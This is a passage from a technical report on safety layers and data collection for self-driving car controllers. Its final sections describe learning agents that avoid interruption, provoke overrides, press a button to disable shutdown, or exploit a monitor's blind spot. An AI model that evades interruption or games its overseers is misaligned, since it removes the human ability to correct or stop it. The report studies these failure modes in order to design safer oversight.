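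Uber's record seems to support the concern, because other vehicles rear-ended its test cars in 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents. According to the NTSB, other vehicles sideswiped the test cars in eight more, and a passing pedestrian damaged a stationary test car in another two. Uber's car was the striking vehicle in only two cases. In one it hit a bent bicycle-lane post, and in the other it hit a parked car after the safety driver steered away from an oncoming vehicle.

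The rear-end crashes may have had causes other than false braking, since drivers also run into cars that are waiting at traffic lights or braking for good reason. If Uber's one-second delay was already in use for most of the period, sudden false braking is a less likely explanation. The NTSB doesn't give the distance the cars had driven, so nobody can compare Uber's rate of these crashes with that of human drivers on the same roads.

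Complaints about production vehicles are more direct evidence. In May 2023, NHTSA opened an investigation of certain Freightliner trucks after 18 complaints of braking without an obstacle, according to *NHTSA*, a November 2026 article in the trucking magazine Land Line. Some of the trucks stopped completely in a traffic lane. The investigation was still active when the article appeared. Truckers elsewhere blamed false activations on overpass shadows and on guardrails in curves.

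Car owners have made similar complaints. Automotive Fleet, a trade magazine, reports that the regulator investigated "phantom braking" in about 400,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years. Owners of some Honda and Mazda models also complained of unexpected braking.

These cases show that false braking can be hazardous, particularly if a heavy vehicle stops on a fast road. They don't show how often it happens or injures anyone, because people may not report it, and some reported false alarms may have been responses to real hazards that the owner didn't notice. Volkswagen told regulators that it had found no severe injuries in 56 rear-end crashes at relative speeds below 50 km/h (31 mph), but acknowledged that the sample was too small to be statistically significant. Rear-end crashes at such speeds are probably much less deadly than hitting a pedestrian at 39 mph,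 so a developer would need strong evidence of frequent, harmful false alarms to justify nearly eliminating emergency braking.

### The US rule on emergency braking

NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), as amended that November, requires new light vehicles to have a collision warning and automatic emergency braking (AEB) that operates at up to 90 mph for a vehicle ahead and 45 mph for a pedestrian. In track tests, the car must not touch the target. Carmakers may not fit a manual switch whose only purpose is to turn AEB off, but AEB may deactivate automatically in certain situations.

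The rule also contains two false-alarm tests. In one, the car drives over a steel plate at 50 mph, and in the other, it passes between two stationary vehicles in the neighbouring lanes. The AEB may add no more than 0.25 g of braking in either test. NHTSA calls these tests only a baseline and says it may treat excessive false braking as a safety defect even in a vehicle that passes them.

Carmakers objected that the ban on contact would cause false alarms. Honda argued that, to avoid all contact at high speeds, current systems would have to brake before they had reliably recognised the hazard. NHTSA replied that well-designed systems wouldn't do so and that manufacturers could use better technology. One 2023 model had avoided contact at least once in every required test with a vehicle ahead, but in only two of five runs of the hardest test.

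Honda is right that missed hazards trade off against false alarms when the sensors and software are fixed, because braking earlier means acting on weaker evidence. NHTSA is also right that better sensors and software can reduce both errors at once. A developer who is about to add a delay should therefore first check whether better recognition would solve the problem.

The evidence on how fast automatic emergency braking (AEB) is improving is mixed. In a 43 mph test by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group, 10% of 2023 models and 56% of 2024 models avoided a stationary vehicle in every run. Of the 2023 systems that the institute rated, only 33 of 194 avoided a pedestrian dummy in every daytime test, and 12 of 114 did so in every night test. A test car that keeps its factory AEB on therefore still needs other safeguards.

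In November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main compliance date for its automatic emergency braking mandate from September 2029 to September 2031. Its *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* reports that 2025 vehicle models struggled to avoid contact consistently at high speed and in low light. The agency also asked for data on false braking and its risks, which suggests it still lacks good measurements of both.

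Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, quotes a safety group that called the delay unnecessary and dangerous. The delay is only a proposal, despite the announcement's title. Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026), in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, explain that the 2029 date stands unless the regulator adopts the change, and that a court challenge by the carmakers' trade association has been on hold since February 2025.

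### Less dangerous ways to handle false alarms

A car can brake lightly while it checks a hazard, instead of suppressing all braking. Light braking has a lower C_false than hard braking, so the threshold rule lets the car start it on weaker evidence. NHTSA considers it unlikely that less than 0.25 g of extra braking would lead to a crash. Suppose the car in the calculation above braked at just under 0.25 g during a one-second check and then at up to 7 m/s², with a jerk limit of 20 m/s³. It would hit the pedestrian at about 35 mph, compared with 43 mph if it didn't brake during the check. That is still much worse than if it had braked hard at once.

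Graded braking would also make many false alarms milder. In the simulation by Betschinske and Peters, 210 of the 250 activations with complete recordings reached only the threshold for moderate braking. But even light braking changes how the car moves and how others respond to it, so it still affects the test data.

An immediate alert changes the car's motion only if the safety driver reacts. A single false alert does little harm, so the system can sound one on much weaker evidence than it needs for hard braking. In Tempe, though, even an immediate alert, 1.2 seconds before impact, would have left a distracted person very little time to look up, understand the situation and brake. Alerts are most useful when they come before the braking, as in Volvo's simulation of the crash, where the warning sounded 1.1 seconds before the AEB acted. Safety drivers may also learn to ignore alerts if false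 ones are frequent.

Lower test speeds make every limit less dangerous. At 25 mph, with the pedestrian 22 metres away, the car stops in about 16 metres even with a jerk limit of 5 m/s³. If it also waits one second before braking, it needs about 27 metres and hits her at 19 mph. With the same wait and a jerk limit of 20 m/s³, it needs almost exactly the 22 metres available. At 25 mph, a developer can therefore use gentle braking or a delay, but probably not both.

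Slow tests, however, give little information about fast roads, where the controller has to recognise hazards from further away. To get that information, developers eventually have to raise the speed, and they should recalculate every delay and force limit before they do.

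## Runtime safety layers that override a learned controller

A runtime safety layer is a separate, usually simpler component that checks what a learned controller is about to do and can override it. In a car, the layer can recalculate many times a second how soon and how hard the car must brake, instead of relying on fixed delays and thresholds. If the layer acts while it can still prevent harm, the developer doesn't have to prove that the controller is safe.

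### The Simplex architecture

Simplex was already about 20 years old when *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) described it. It has three parts:

- **The advanced controller** normally operates the system. It can be a neural network that nobody has verified.
- **The trusted backup** is a simpler controller that performs less well but keeps the system safe. In a car, it might only brake and stay in lane.
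- **The monitor** decides which controller's commands reach the system.

Engineers verify the backup and the monitor in advance, so the system should stay under control even if the advanced controller has bugs.

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) distinguishes admissible states, which satisfy every safety constraint, from recoverable ones, in which the backup controller can keep the system safe from then on. For example, a car travelling at 20 m/s that can brake at 7 m/s² needs 20² / (2 × 7) = 28.6 metres to stop. If an obstacle is 10 metres ahead, the car's state is admissible because it hasn't hit anything yet, but it isn't recoverable because braking can no longer prevent the collision.

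The monitor repeats the same steps in every control cycle:

1. The advanced controller proposes an action.
2. The monitor checks whether the system would still be in a recoverable state after that action.
3. If it would, the action goes ahead. If not, the backup takes over.
4. Once the system is safe and stable again, the monitor can return control to the advanced controller.

The rule in the second step, called the switching condition, needs a margin because the system keeps moving between checks. Suppose the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds and the car can accelerate at 3 m/s². Before the next check, the car could travel 2 metres and reach 20.3 m/s, and it would then need another 29.4 metres to stop. The monitor should therefore switch when the obstacle is a little over 31 metres away, or earlier if the brakes are slow to respond.

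Uber's emergency logic in Tempe registered an emergency only once the car could no longer avoid a collision within its own limits on braking.

*Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) identifies abrupt handovers as one of the main difficulties of switching between controllers and proposes blending the two controllers' commands. However, *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) points out that blended control is hard to certify formally.

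Engineers also disagree about how much of the design they must verify in advance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) contrasts designs that place most of the verification burden on the backup, monitor and switching logic with designs that assume nothing about the backup. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) takes the second approach. It replaces advance verification of the backup with checks while the system runs, so even the backup can be a neural network.

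### Shielding

A shield blocks actions that would break a formal rule. Engineers usually write the rule in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must always or never happen, such as "never enter the junction while the light is red". Software then converts the rule into a safety automaton. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) defines this as a finite set of states, some marked safe, with transitions that show which state follows each event. Once the automaton leaves the safe states, it can never return.

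The shield checks the controller's proposed action against the automaton. For a moving car, it has to look ahead, because a car half a metre from the stop line may be going too fast to stop in time.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) applied the method to software that learns by trial and error. The shield doesn't depend on how the learning algorithm works, and in the reported experiments the shielded agents performed at least as well as the unshielded ones. The main drawback is that the developer needs at least an approximate model of which actions are unsafe in which situations. Such a model is fairly easy to build for stopping at a red light but much harder for "never hit a pedestrian", because it has to cover what the pedestrian might do.

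### Control barrier function filters

A control barrier function filter makes the smallest change to the controller's action that keeps the system in a safe set of states. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, express it as an optimisation problem that the filter solves in every control cycle:

choose u to minimise ½‖u − k(x)‖²

subject to ∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x))

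The symbols mean the following:

- x is the state of the system, such as a car's position and speed.
- u is the action that the filter sends to the system, such as an acceleration.
- k(x) is the action that the learned controller proposes, and ‖u − k(x)‖ is the size of the change to it.
- f(x) is how fast the state changes when the action is zero, and g(x) is the effect of the action, so the state changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)u.
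- h(x) is the barrier function, which is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones.
- ∇h(x) is the gradient of h, so the left side of the constraint is the rate at which h changes.
- α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, which sets how fast h may fall.

The constraint lets h fall quickly well inside the safe set, where h is large, but does not let it fall at the edge, where h is zero, so the system cannot leave. If noise or a modelling error pushes the system out anyway, the constraint forces h to rise again.

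Take a car at distance d from a stationary obstacle, travelling at speed v. Its state is (d, v), and the action u is its acceleration, which is negative when it brakes. The distance shrinks at rate v, and the speed changes at rate u. If the car can brake at up to b, a suitable barrier function is the distance left over after a full stop:

h = d − v² / (2b)

This changes at the rate −v − vu/b. With α(h) = γh, where γ is a constant, the constraint becomes −v − vu/b ≥ −γh, which rearranges to

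u ≤ b(γh/v − 1).

The filter applies the controller's proposed acceleration or this limit, whichever is lower. The table assumes v = 20 m/s, b = 7 m/s², γ = 1 per second, and a controller that has not detected the obstacle and proposes to hold its speed. Each row is a separate situation, since a car that had braked earlier would be travelling more slowly.

| Distance to obstacle (m) | Spare distance h (m) | Acceleration limit (m/s²) | Acceleration applied (m/s²) |
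|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 31.4 | +4.0 | 0 |
| 48.6 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | 11.4 | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| 32 | 3.4 | −5.8 | −5.8 |
| 28.6 | 0 | −7.0 | −7.0 |

The filter thus starts by braking gently. A Simplex backup that only brakes hard would not intervene until about 31 metres, and would then stop the car abruptly. If the controller were already braking at 4 m/s² at 40 metres, the filter would change nothing.

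The general problem assumes that the system can carry out any action, however extreme. Real brakes have a limit, b, so the example builds it into h. Even so, the guarantee holds only if the car starts inside the safe set. In Tempe, with 22 metres left at 19.2 m/s and braking capped at 7 m/s², h was about −4.3 metres. The constraint would have required 8.6 m/s² of braking, so the problem had no solution within the cap.

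### SafetyNet

Vitelli, Chang and colleagues (2021), in Toyota's self-driving division, used a similar layer on public roads in *SafetyNet*. They trained a planner to imitate 300 hours of expert driving. A rule-based fallback layer checked whether each planned trajectory was physically feasible, obeyed traffic rules and avoided the predicted positions of other road users. If a trajectory failed a check, the layer generated alternatives, such as keeping a distance or making an emergency stop, and chose the acceptable one closest to the original plan.

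The well-known result is a 95% reduction in collisions compared with the planner alone, and it comes from simulation:

| Events per 1,000 simulated miles | Planner alone | With fallback layer |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 |
| Passiveness (driving much more slowly than the recorded car and falling behind it) | 213.9 | 277.0 |

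The team used 80 hours of recorded city driving that the planner had not trained on, cut into 25-second scenes. Other road users could slow down to avoid a collision but kept to their recorded paths. Coming within 5 cm of a road user, an obstacle or the road boundary counted as a collision, so many of these events might have been harmless. The scenes contained only what the car's perception system had recorded, so a pedestrian it had missed would not have been in the simulation. The 95% therefore excludes one of the most important kinds of failure.

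The team then drove more than 150 miles in central San Francisco with safety drivers supervising. The fallback layer was in control for about 7.9% of the driving time. The test showed that the combination could handle real traffic, but it was far too short to confirm the 95%, because at the simulated rate of 4.6 collisions per 1,000 miles, the car would average only 0.7 collisions in 150 miles. Vitelli and colleagues do not report how often the safety drivers took over.

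In simulation, the fallback layer kept safety events close to zero even with planners trained on much less data. Vitelli and colleagues concluded that developers could safely deploy immature planners, trained on less than 50 hours of data, and so develop them faster. That would be very useful for testing, but the simulation doesn't justify the conclusion. A worse planner makes the car depend on the fallback layer more often, so any hazards the layer misses matter more.

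### Recent tests of driving shields

Later studies have also found substantial benefits, again in simulation. In *Safety Reference Benchmarks with Avoidability Criteria for Evaluating Autonomous Driving Systems*, Tran, Riviere and colleagues tested Autoware, an open-source modular ADS that companies have adapted for commercial taxis and buses. In their chosen scenarios, an oncoming car made a U-turn or swerved into the test car's lane, and a careful human driver could only just have avoided a collision by braking. Their shield triggered emergency braking when the estimated time to collision fell below two seconds.

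Autoware collided in 44 of 72 swerve runs without the shield and in three with it. In U-turns where the test car was in the second-innermost lane, collisions fell from nine in 30 runs to none. Some collisions were narrowly avoided, with a minimum time to collision of 0.02 seconds.

The experiment included no ordinary traffic, so it doesn't show how often the shield would brake needlessly. Tran and colleagues also tested six end-to-end agents, but without a shield, so the results don't establish whether it would help learned drivers as much as it helped Autoware. Five of the agents collided in 89 of their combined 90 swerve runs, while the sixth avoided a collision in all 18 of its runs.

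*Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, 2026) adds a safety layer to an end-to-end driving agent. The guard turns five rules, covering matters such as red lights and pedestrians, into limits on throttle, braking and steering. It replaces any command outside those limits with the nearest permitted one, much as a barrier function filter does. On 100 short routes with unfamiliar objects and layouts, each run three times, the share with a pedestrian collision fell from 6.3% to 3.0%, and the share completed successfully rose from 70.7% to 81.3%. The results without the guard came from a public leaderboard and those with it from the researchers' own runs, so differences between the two set-ups may explain part of the change.

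*Argus* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) applies a Simplex-like design to three end-to-end driving systems. A monitor predicts collisions up to three seconds ahead. If hazards persist over several checks, a rule-based driver takes over, and it returns control only after a run of safe readings. Driving scores, which combine progress along the route with penalties for violations, improved by 150% on average. That figure is misleading because it averages a 54% gain on short routes with a 247% gain on long ones, where scores rose from less than 1 to about 2 out of 100. None of the systems completed a long route, with or without Argus. On the short routes, which are more informative, the layer roughly halved collisions per kilometre.

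### Shared perception errors

A safety layer can act only on hazards it detects. Wang and colleagues measured the effect of this limit by running Argus with a camera-based model of the surroundings and again with exact information from the simulator. On the short routes, camera-based Argus reduced violations of stop signs and red lights by 51%, while exact information eliminated them. Collisions fell by 51% with the camera-based model and 57% with exact information, so many of the remaining collisions must have had causes other than perception.

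Many safety layers get their list of objects from the same perception software as the controller. If that software classifies a pedestrian as a parked vehicle, the controller plans to drive past her. The safety layer predicts that the vehicle will stay where it is and approves the plan, though its calculation may be correct for a parked vehicle. In Tempe, a safety layer that relied on Uber's classifications and predicted paths would have found no obstacle in the car's path until 1.5 seconds before impact.

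A safety layer can provide much less protection if it shares the controller's classification errors. Suppose a controller mishandles one hazard in 10,000 and the safety layer misses one in 100. If their errors are independent, both fail for one hazard in a million. But if half of the controller's failures come from classification errors that the layer shares, both fail for about one hazard in 20,000, so the layer prevents only about half of the controller's failures instead of 99%.

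A safety layer can still prevent collisions when it shares some perception with the controller. Autoware usually located the oncoming car fairly accurately but predicted its path badly, which may be why a shield that used the same detected objects still prevented most collisions. A separate sensor gives better protection. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues built a guard that uses radar to detect solid objects without classifying them, and in one run it stopped the car from driving into a painted wall that the agent had treated as open road. However, the guard counts an object as a threat only if the object is close to the car's planned path, so it might still react late to someone walking towards that path from the next lane.

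### Wrong models of other road users

Even with perfect perception, a safety layer has to predict what other people will do. Argus assumes that pedestrians keep walking at a constant speed and direction, and it enlarges the space around them to allow for error. Its safety guarantee also assumes accurate perception and dynamics. SafetyNet also had trouble with unexpected behaviour. In one simulated failure, the planner had brought the car close to the centre line when an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed, and the fallback could not keep a comfortable distance between them.

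A layer could instead assume the worst, for example that any pedestrian on the pavement might step into the road at any moment. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues calculate the highest speed from which a car can stop within a distance d as √(2ad), where a is its braking rate. At 7 m/s², that speed is 26 mph for a pedestrian 10 metres ahead and 14 mph for one 3 metres ahead. The car would have to slow almost to a stop for everyone standing near the kerb.

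A safety layer can also use an inaccurate model of the car. The rule-based driver in Argus treats 20 m/s² as a normal braking rate, more than twice the rate police measured on the road in Tempe. A developer would have to change that setting and repeat the tests before using the layer in a real car.

### No safe action left

Sometimes every available action is dangerous. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues describe a run in which the agent steered into the oncoming lane and no permitted command remained. The guard stopped the car, and the simulator recorded a timeout rather than a collision. On a real road, a car stopped in the oncoming lane could easily cause a crash.

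Designers can try to find out in advance where a safety filter will have no solution. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, derive conditions under which a barrier filter always has a solution despite actuator limits, but only for systems with linear dynamics. *AutoAgent0* (2026) proposes a more flexible backup, which plans and revises a recovery trajectory when none of the driving system's proposals passes the safety check. This backup could avoid some unnecessary stops, but its added complexity makes it harder to verify.

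When no action is safe, the layer should usually still brake hard to soften the impact, which Uber's rules did not allow.

### Excessive caution

Safety layers often prevent collisions by slowing the car. The guard on the end-to-end agent increased the share of routes with minimum-speed violations from 72.3% to 92.0%, and more routes timed out. On familiar routes, where the agent already drove well, the guard reduced the success rate from 93.3% to 92.3%. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues argue that benchmarks should treat a cautious stop as a different kind of outcome from a collision. That is reasonable for a single stop, but a car that repeatedly stops in traffic creates hazards. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) warns that over-conservative monitors can make a car freeze.

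Barrier function filters can make a system freeze. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) explains that a filter can create stable resting points that the original controller did not have. For example, a car might stop behind a parked van and stay there because the controller keeps issuing a command to drive forward and the filter keeps cancelling it.

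Developers can set a safety layer to intervene later, which also leaves more of the controller's own behaviour in the test data. In the worked example, raising γ from 1 to 5 per second would delay the first intervention until the obstacle was 32.6 metres away instead of 48.6. Developers could observe the controller for another 16 metres, but the spare distance when braking began would fall from 20 metres to 4. Those 4 metres would have to cover every error in the measured distance, the measured speed and the assumed strength of the brakes.

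## Collecting realistic data while interventions stay on

The main argument for disabling a safety function is that its interventions spoil the data, which is partly true. When automatic emergency braking stops a car, developers can't observe what the controller would have done next, but they can estimate it. They can also train the controller on the intervention. They should compare what they would gain by disabling the function with what these methods already provide.

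### Censored outcomes

Statisticians call an observation censored when recording stops before the outcome occurs. For example, if a medical study ends while a patient is still alive, researchers know only that she survived at least that long. An intervention censors a test drive in a similar way, because it happens before the controller has either dealt with the hazard or failed to.

Interventions happen mostly when a collision looks likely, so they censor the outcomes developers most need. Censoring would matter less if interventions happened at random.

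Suppose two controllers each drive a million miles with a safety driver and AEB. The developers can see only the last two rows of this table:

| | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions if nothing had intervened | 20 | 4 |
| Collisions that interventions prevented | 19 | 2 |
| Actual collisions | 1 | 2 |
| All interventions | 300 | 40 |

A developer who counts only actual collisions would conclude that controller A is twice as safe as controller B, although A is five times as dangerous without safeguards. This could happen if A's mistakes are early, obvious and easier to catch than B's late ones. Removing the safeguards would raise A's collisions from one to 20.

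Counting every intervention as a collision is also wrong, because most interventions were unnecessary. If interventions never cause collisions, the number of collisions without them would have been between 1 and 301 for A and between 2 and 42 for B. These ranges overlap, so the developers cannot tell from the counts alone which controller is safer. They have to work out what would have happened in each case without the intervention.

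The cause of an intervention may be unclear. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) examines moments when driver-assistance systems disengaged. The driver may have acted, or the system may have switched itself off, and the timing of the driver's inputs does not always show which. *DRARL* (2025) uses disengagements from road tests in Beijing and Guangzhou to improve a driving policy. It tries to separate real policy failures from casual takeovers and from takeovers for unrelated reasons.

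Interventions also change which situations the controller encounters. If the safety driver always takes over when the car drifts towards the next lane, the controller never has to steer back from halfway across the line. The developers then have no evidence that it can recover from its own mistakes, and it has had no practice doing so.

### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, a car sends live sensor data to a controller and records the controller's decisions without carrying them out, while a human or another version of the software drives. The controller can't hurt anyone, so the developer has no reason to switch off a safety function.

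Shadow mode shows how often the controller's decisions differ from the driver's and whether its perception works in real light and weather. It is particularly good for finding false alarms. If an emergency-braking function would have braked hard, but the driver kept the same speed and hit nothing, the braking was not needed to prevent a collision. A developer could therefore try a shorter delay or a lower threshold in shadow mode and count the extra false alarms before letting the new setting control the brakes.

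Shadow mode can't show the effects of decisions the car doesn't carry out. For example, the controller's errors don't accumulate. If the controller were driving at 20 m/s and steered one degree too far to the left, the car would be about a metre off course after three seconds. In shadow mode, the driver keeps the car in the middle of the lane, so the log shows only a steady one-degree disagreement, which looks harmless.

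The other problem is that people react to what the car actually does. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) gives a hypothetical example in which a car run by Waymo, a self-driving car company, starts to slow down for a pedestrian on the pavement. The safety driver sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and speeds up again, so the driver behind has no need to brake. If developers replay the recording with the Waymo car still slowing, the car behind appears to drive into it. If the Waymo car had really kept slowing, the driver behind would probably have slowed down too.

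Collecting more miles in shadow mode doesn't solve this. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* that each real episode unfolds under only one action, so there is no recording of what would have happened under any other.

### Waymo's counterfactual simulations

Counterfactual simulation tries to fill this gap by simulating what would have happened without the intervention. Schwall and colleagues, who worked at Waymo, applied it to disengagements around Phoenix, Arizona, in four steps:

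1. They gave Waymo's driving software the car's position, speed and acceleration just before the disengagement, along with the recorded sensor data, and simulated how the software would have continued. They used the version that had been running in the car.
2. They checked whether the simulated car ever overlapped with the recorded position of another road user.
3. If it did, they replaced that road user's recorded path with a prediction from a model of how people brake or swerve to avoid collisions.
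4. If the two still touched, they counted a simulated contact and estimated its severity from the speed and angle of impact and from what the car had hit or been hit by.

Schwall and colleagues counted 47 contacts, 18 actual and 29 simulated. Their data cover 6.1 million miles with safety drivers in 2019 and 65,000 miles with nobody behind the wheel in 2019 and 2020. In two of the simulated cases, a real contact also occurred, but the simulation predicted a worse one without the safety driver.

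| Type of contact | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
| Angled, with a crossing or turning vehicle | 1 | 14 |
| Sideswipe in the same direction | 1 | 9 |
| Pedestrian or cyclist touching the stopped Waymo car | 1 | 2 |
| Reversing | 1 | 1 |
| Head-on | 0 | 1 |

The table shows how much censoring can distort an assessment of the risks. Someone looking only at the actual contacts would conclude that the main danger was being hit from behind, usually at low speed. A safety driver can do little to prevent that, but can often avoid a vehicle that turns across the car's path, so nearly all the angled collisions come from simulation. Five of the eight contacts severe enough to set off an airbag also come from simulation, including the most severe one.

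### Errors in the models of other people

The simulated contacts are only as reliable as the models of other road users. Waymo's models produced a single response to each situation, whereas real drivers' responses vary. Suppose a car is following 20 metres behind the test car, both are travelling at 15 m/s, and both brake equally hard to a stop. To avoid a collision, the following driver needs a gap of at least 15 m/s times her reaction time. If the model uses a reaction time of one second, the required gap is 15 metres and the simulation predicts no contact. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds needs 22.5 metres and hits the test car. If one driver in ten is that slow, 100 such disengagements would have led to about ten collisions, but the simulation predicts none.

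Simulations can also overstate the danger. In the simulated head-on collision, the Waymo car stopped and a vehicle driving on the wrong side of the road hit it at 29 mph. Schwall and colleagues assumed that the other driver would not swerve or brake, because the driving suggested impairment or fatigue. That assumption is plausible, but the collision might not have happened if the driver had swerved.

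Small errors in the simulation matter because simulated contacts are so rare. Schwall and colleagues report that more than 99.9% of disengagements led to no simulated contact, which implies more than 27,000 disengagements. If the simulation had wrongly shown no contact in one in 1,000 of them, it would have missed about as many contacts as it found. Outsiders can't check this because the behaviour models are proprietary. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge the general problem and describe the simulations as informative but not definitive.

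Counterfactual simulation is most reliable over short periods. In the earlier example of a car approaching a pedestrian, a developer can run the same software forward from the moment the AEB acted to check whether the controller would have braked 0.3 seconds later. Other people could hardly have reacted in that time, so the simulation needs few assumptions about them. If a safety driver takes over five seconds before a possible collision, the simulation depends much more on assumptions about what other people would have done. The case for disabling a function to get better data is therefore weakest for AEB, which usually acts at the last moment.

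### Current practice

Waymo's published figures describe its 2019 software, and methods have developed since then. Modelling other people is still difficult. In the crash simulations in *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025), the other vehicle follows a fixed path, which is less realistic than Waymo's 2020 method. Developers also use counterfactual simulation for more than counting collisions. *XMind* (2026) cites one project that separates avoidable planning failures from unavoidable ones, and another that turns simulated alternatives into corrected training examples.

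A newer approach uses world models, which are neural networks that generate future video or other predictions of a scene. Zhang and colleagues report that Waymo has demonstrated one by simulating a recorded drive along a different route. But they identify a flaw in the usual way of asking such models what would have happened. The model receives the video up to the decision, H, and the alternative action, a′, and predicts a future Y from

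p(Y | H, a′).

The developer, however, also knows what happened next in the real drive, F, and wants

p(Y under a′ | H, F).

For example, suppose a red car came out of a side street just after the decision. The red car is in F but not in H, so the model may generate a convincing video without it. Zhang and colleagues tested two world models in a driving simulator, where they could rerun the same scene with a different action and see the true outcome. Neither model's predictions matched it. The results improved substantially when the researchers copied what the camera had recorded into the new viewpoint and used the model to fill in only the rest.

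The method assumes that other road users do exactly what they did before. It is used only for roughly the first second after the action changes, since drivers take about that long to react. It can therefore help with late interventions but not with longer interactions.

Developers can fully check their predictions only after removing the safeguard. *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025) describes how Waymo treats its performance figures as predictions until deployment and then analyses the actual results.

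### Training on interventions

An intervention that spoils a measurement can still be useful for training. In a method called DAgger, developers let the controller act, ask an expert what the controller should have done in the situations it reached, and add the answers to the training data. The controller can then learn from the situations its own mistakes lead to.

*UniIntervene++* (2026), a paper on training robots, describes several successors. In HG-DAgger, the human supervisor decides when to take over. This suits road tests because safety drivers already do this, and their steering and braking show the controller how to recover. ThriftyDAgger instead triggers interventions based on how novel and risky the situation is.

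Safety drivers' corrections aren't always good driving, though. A driver who notices a hazard late may swerve violently, which the controller shouldn't copy. A method called RLIF penalizes the controller when an intervention starts and doesn't assume that the correction was close to ideal. The controller could still learn the wrong lesson from a takeover made for no safety reason, so developers have to sort their disengagements first. It can learn less from an AEB intervention than from a human one, because even when the alarm is real, the intervention shows only that the car should have braked.

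### Learning while a human blocks dangerous actions

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tested whether software could learn by trial and error without ever making a catastrophic mistake. It used three Atari games and defined a catastrophe in each, such as losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. For about four and a half hours, a human watched every frame and blocked catastrophic actions. The researchers then trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate the human's decisions and take over the job.

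The agents had no catastrophes in Pong or Space Invaders. In Road Runner, where the catastrophes were more varied, the Blocker cut deaths from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame. The blocked agents also improved faster and scored better than agents that were penalized for catastrophes but could still cause them. This suggests that interventions don't necessarily harm training, though city traffic is far more complex than these games.

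The experiment also shows why developers shouldn't remove a safeguard just because the controller has learned to avoid the danger. After mastering Pong, the agent still attempted a catastrophic action in about 1% of games. The rate fell when the researchers stopped the agent from learning, so they attributed the attempts to the network forgetting about catastrophes as it learned other things.

In Road Runner, an agent could score more points by dying at the right moment and repeating the first level. After 16 million frames, it discovered that it could do this in the top right corner of the screen, where an early version of the Blocker failed to recognise the danger. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the training labels, and deaths fell by a factor of 20. A driving controller that learns under AEB could similarly settle on manoeuvres that AEB fails to recognise as dangerous.

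Human supervision is also expensive. Saunders and colleagues estimate the time it takes as

C = t × ρ × N,

where t is the time a human needs per observation, ρ is the number of observations per catastrophic one, and N is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs. In Pong, this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or a little over four hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, ρ rose to about 100,000, and collecting the same 120 examples would have taken about 110 days. A controller that is good enough for public roads would presumably produce dangerous examples even more rarely. Developers would do better to collect them in simulation or on a test track, where they can also slow things down for the human, as the researchers did with the games.

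### Avoiding, provoking or relying on the override

A controller that learns from reward may also learn about the override. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, a human shuts it down and brings it in, so it earns nothing. Going outside is therefore worth 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although its designers wanted it to fetch the boxes.

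Similarly, a driving controller that loses reward at every takeover could learn to avoid busy streets. If it loses nothing when the AEB stops the car, it could learn to leave the braking to the AEB. It could even learn to provoke interventions if they get it out of situations it handles badly.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a small test of whether an agent avoids being interrupted. The agent has to pass through a corridor where it has a 50% chance of being stopped for the rest of the run, but it can take a longer route to press a button that disables the interruption. Pressing the button earns more reward on average, so an ordinary reward-maximising agent has an incentive to press it.

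Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if, despite interruptions during training, it ends up choosing the actions that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. Whether this happens depends on the learning rule. Two standard rules estimate the value of an action from the reward r it earns and the value Q of what can follow:

Q-learning: r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

Sarsa: r + γ × Q(s′, a′)

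Here s′ is the next situation, a′ is an action in that situation, and γ discounts future reward. Q-learning uses the best available next action, while Sarsa uses the one the agent actually takes, even if an override imposed it.

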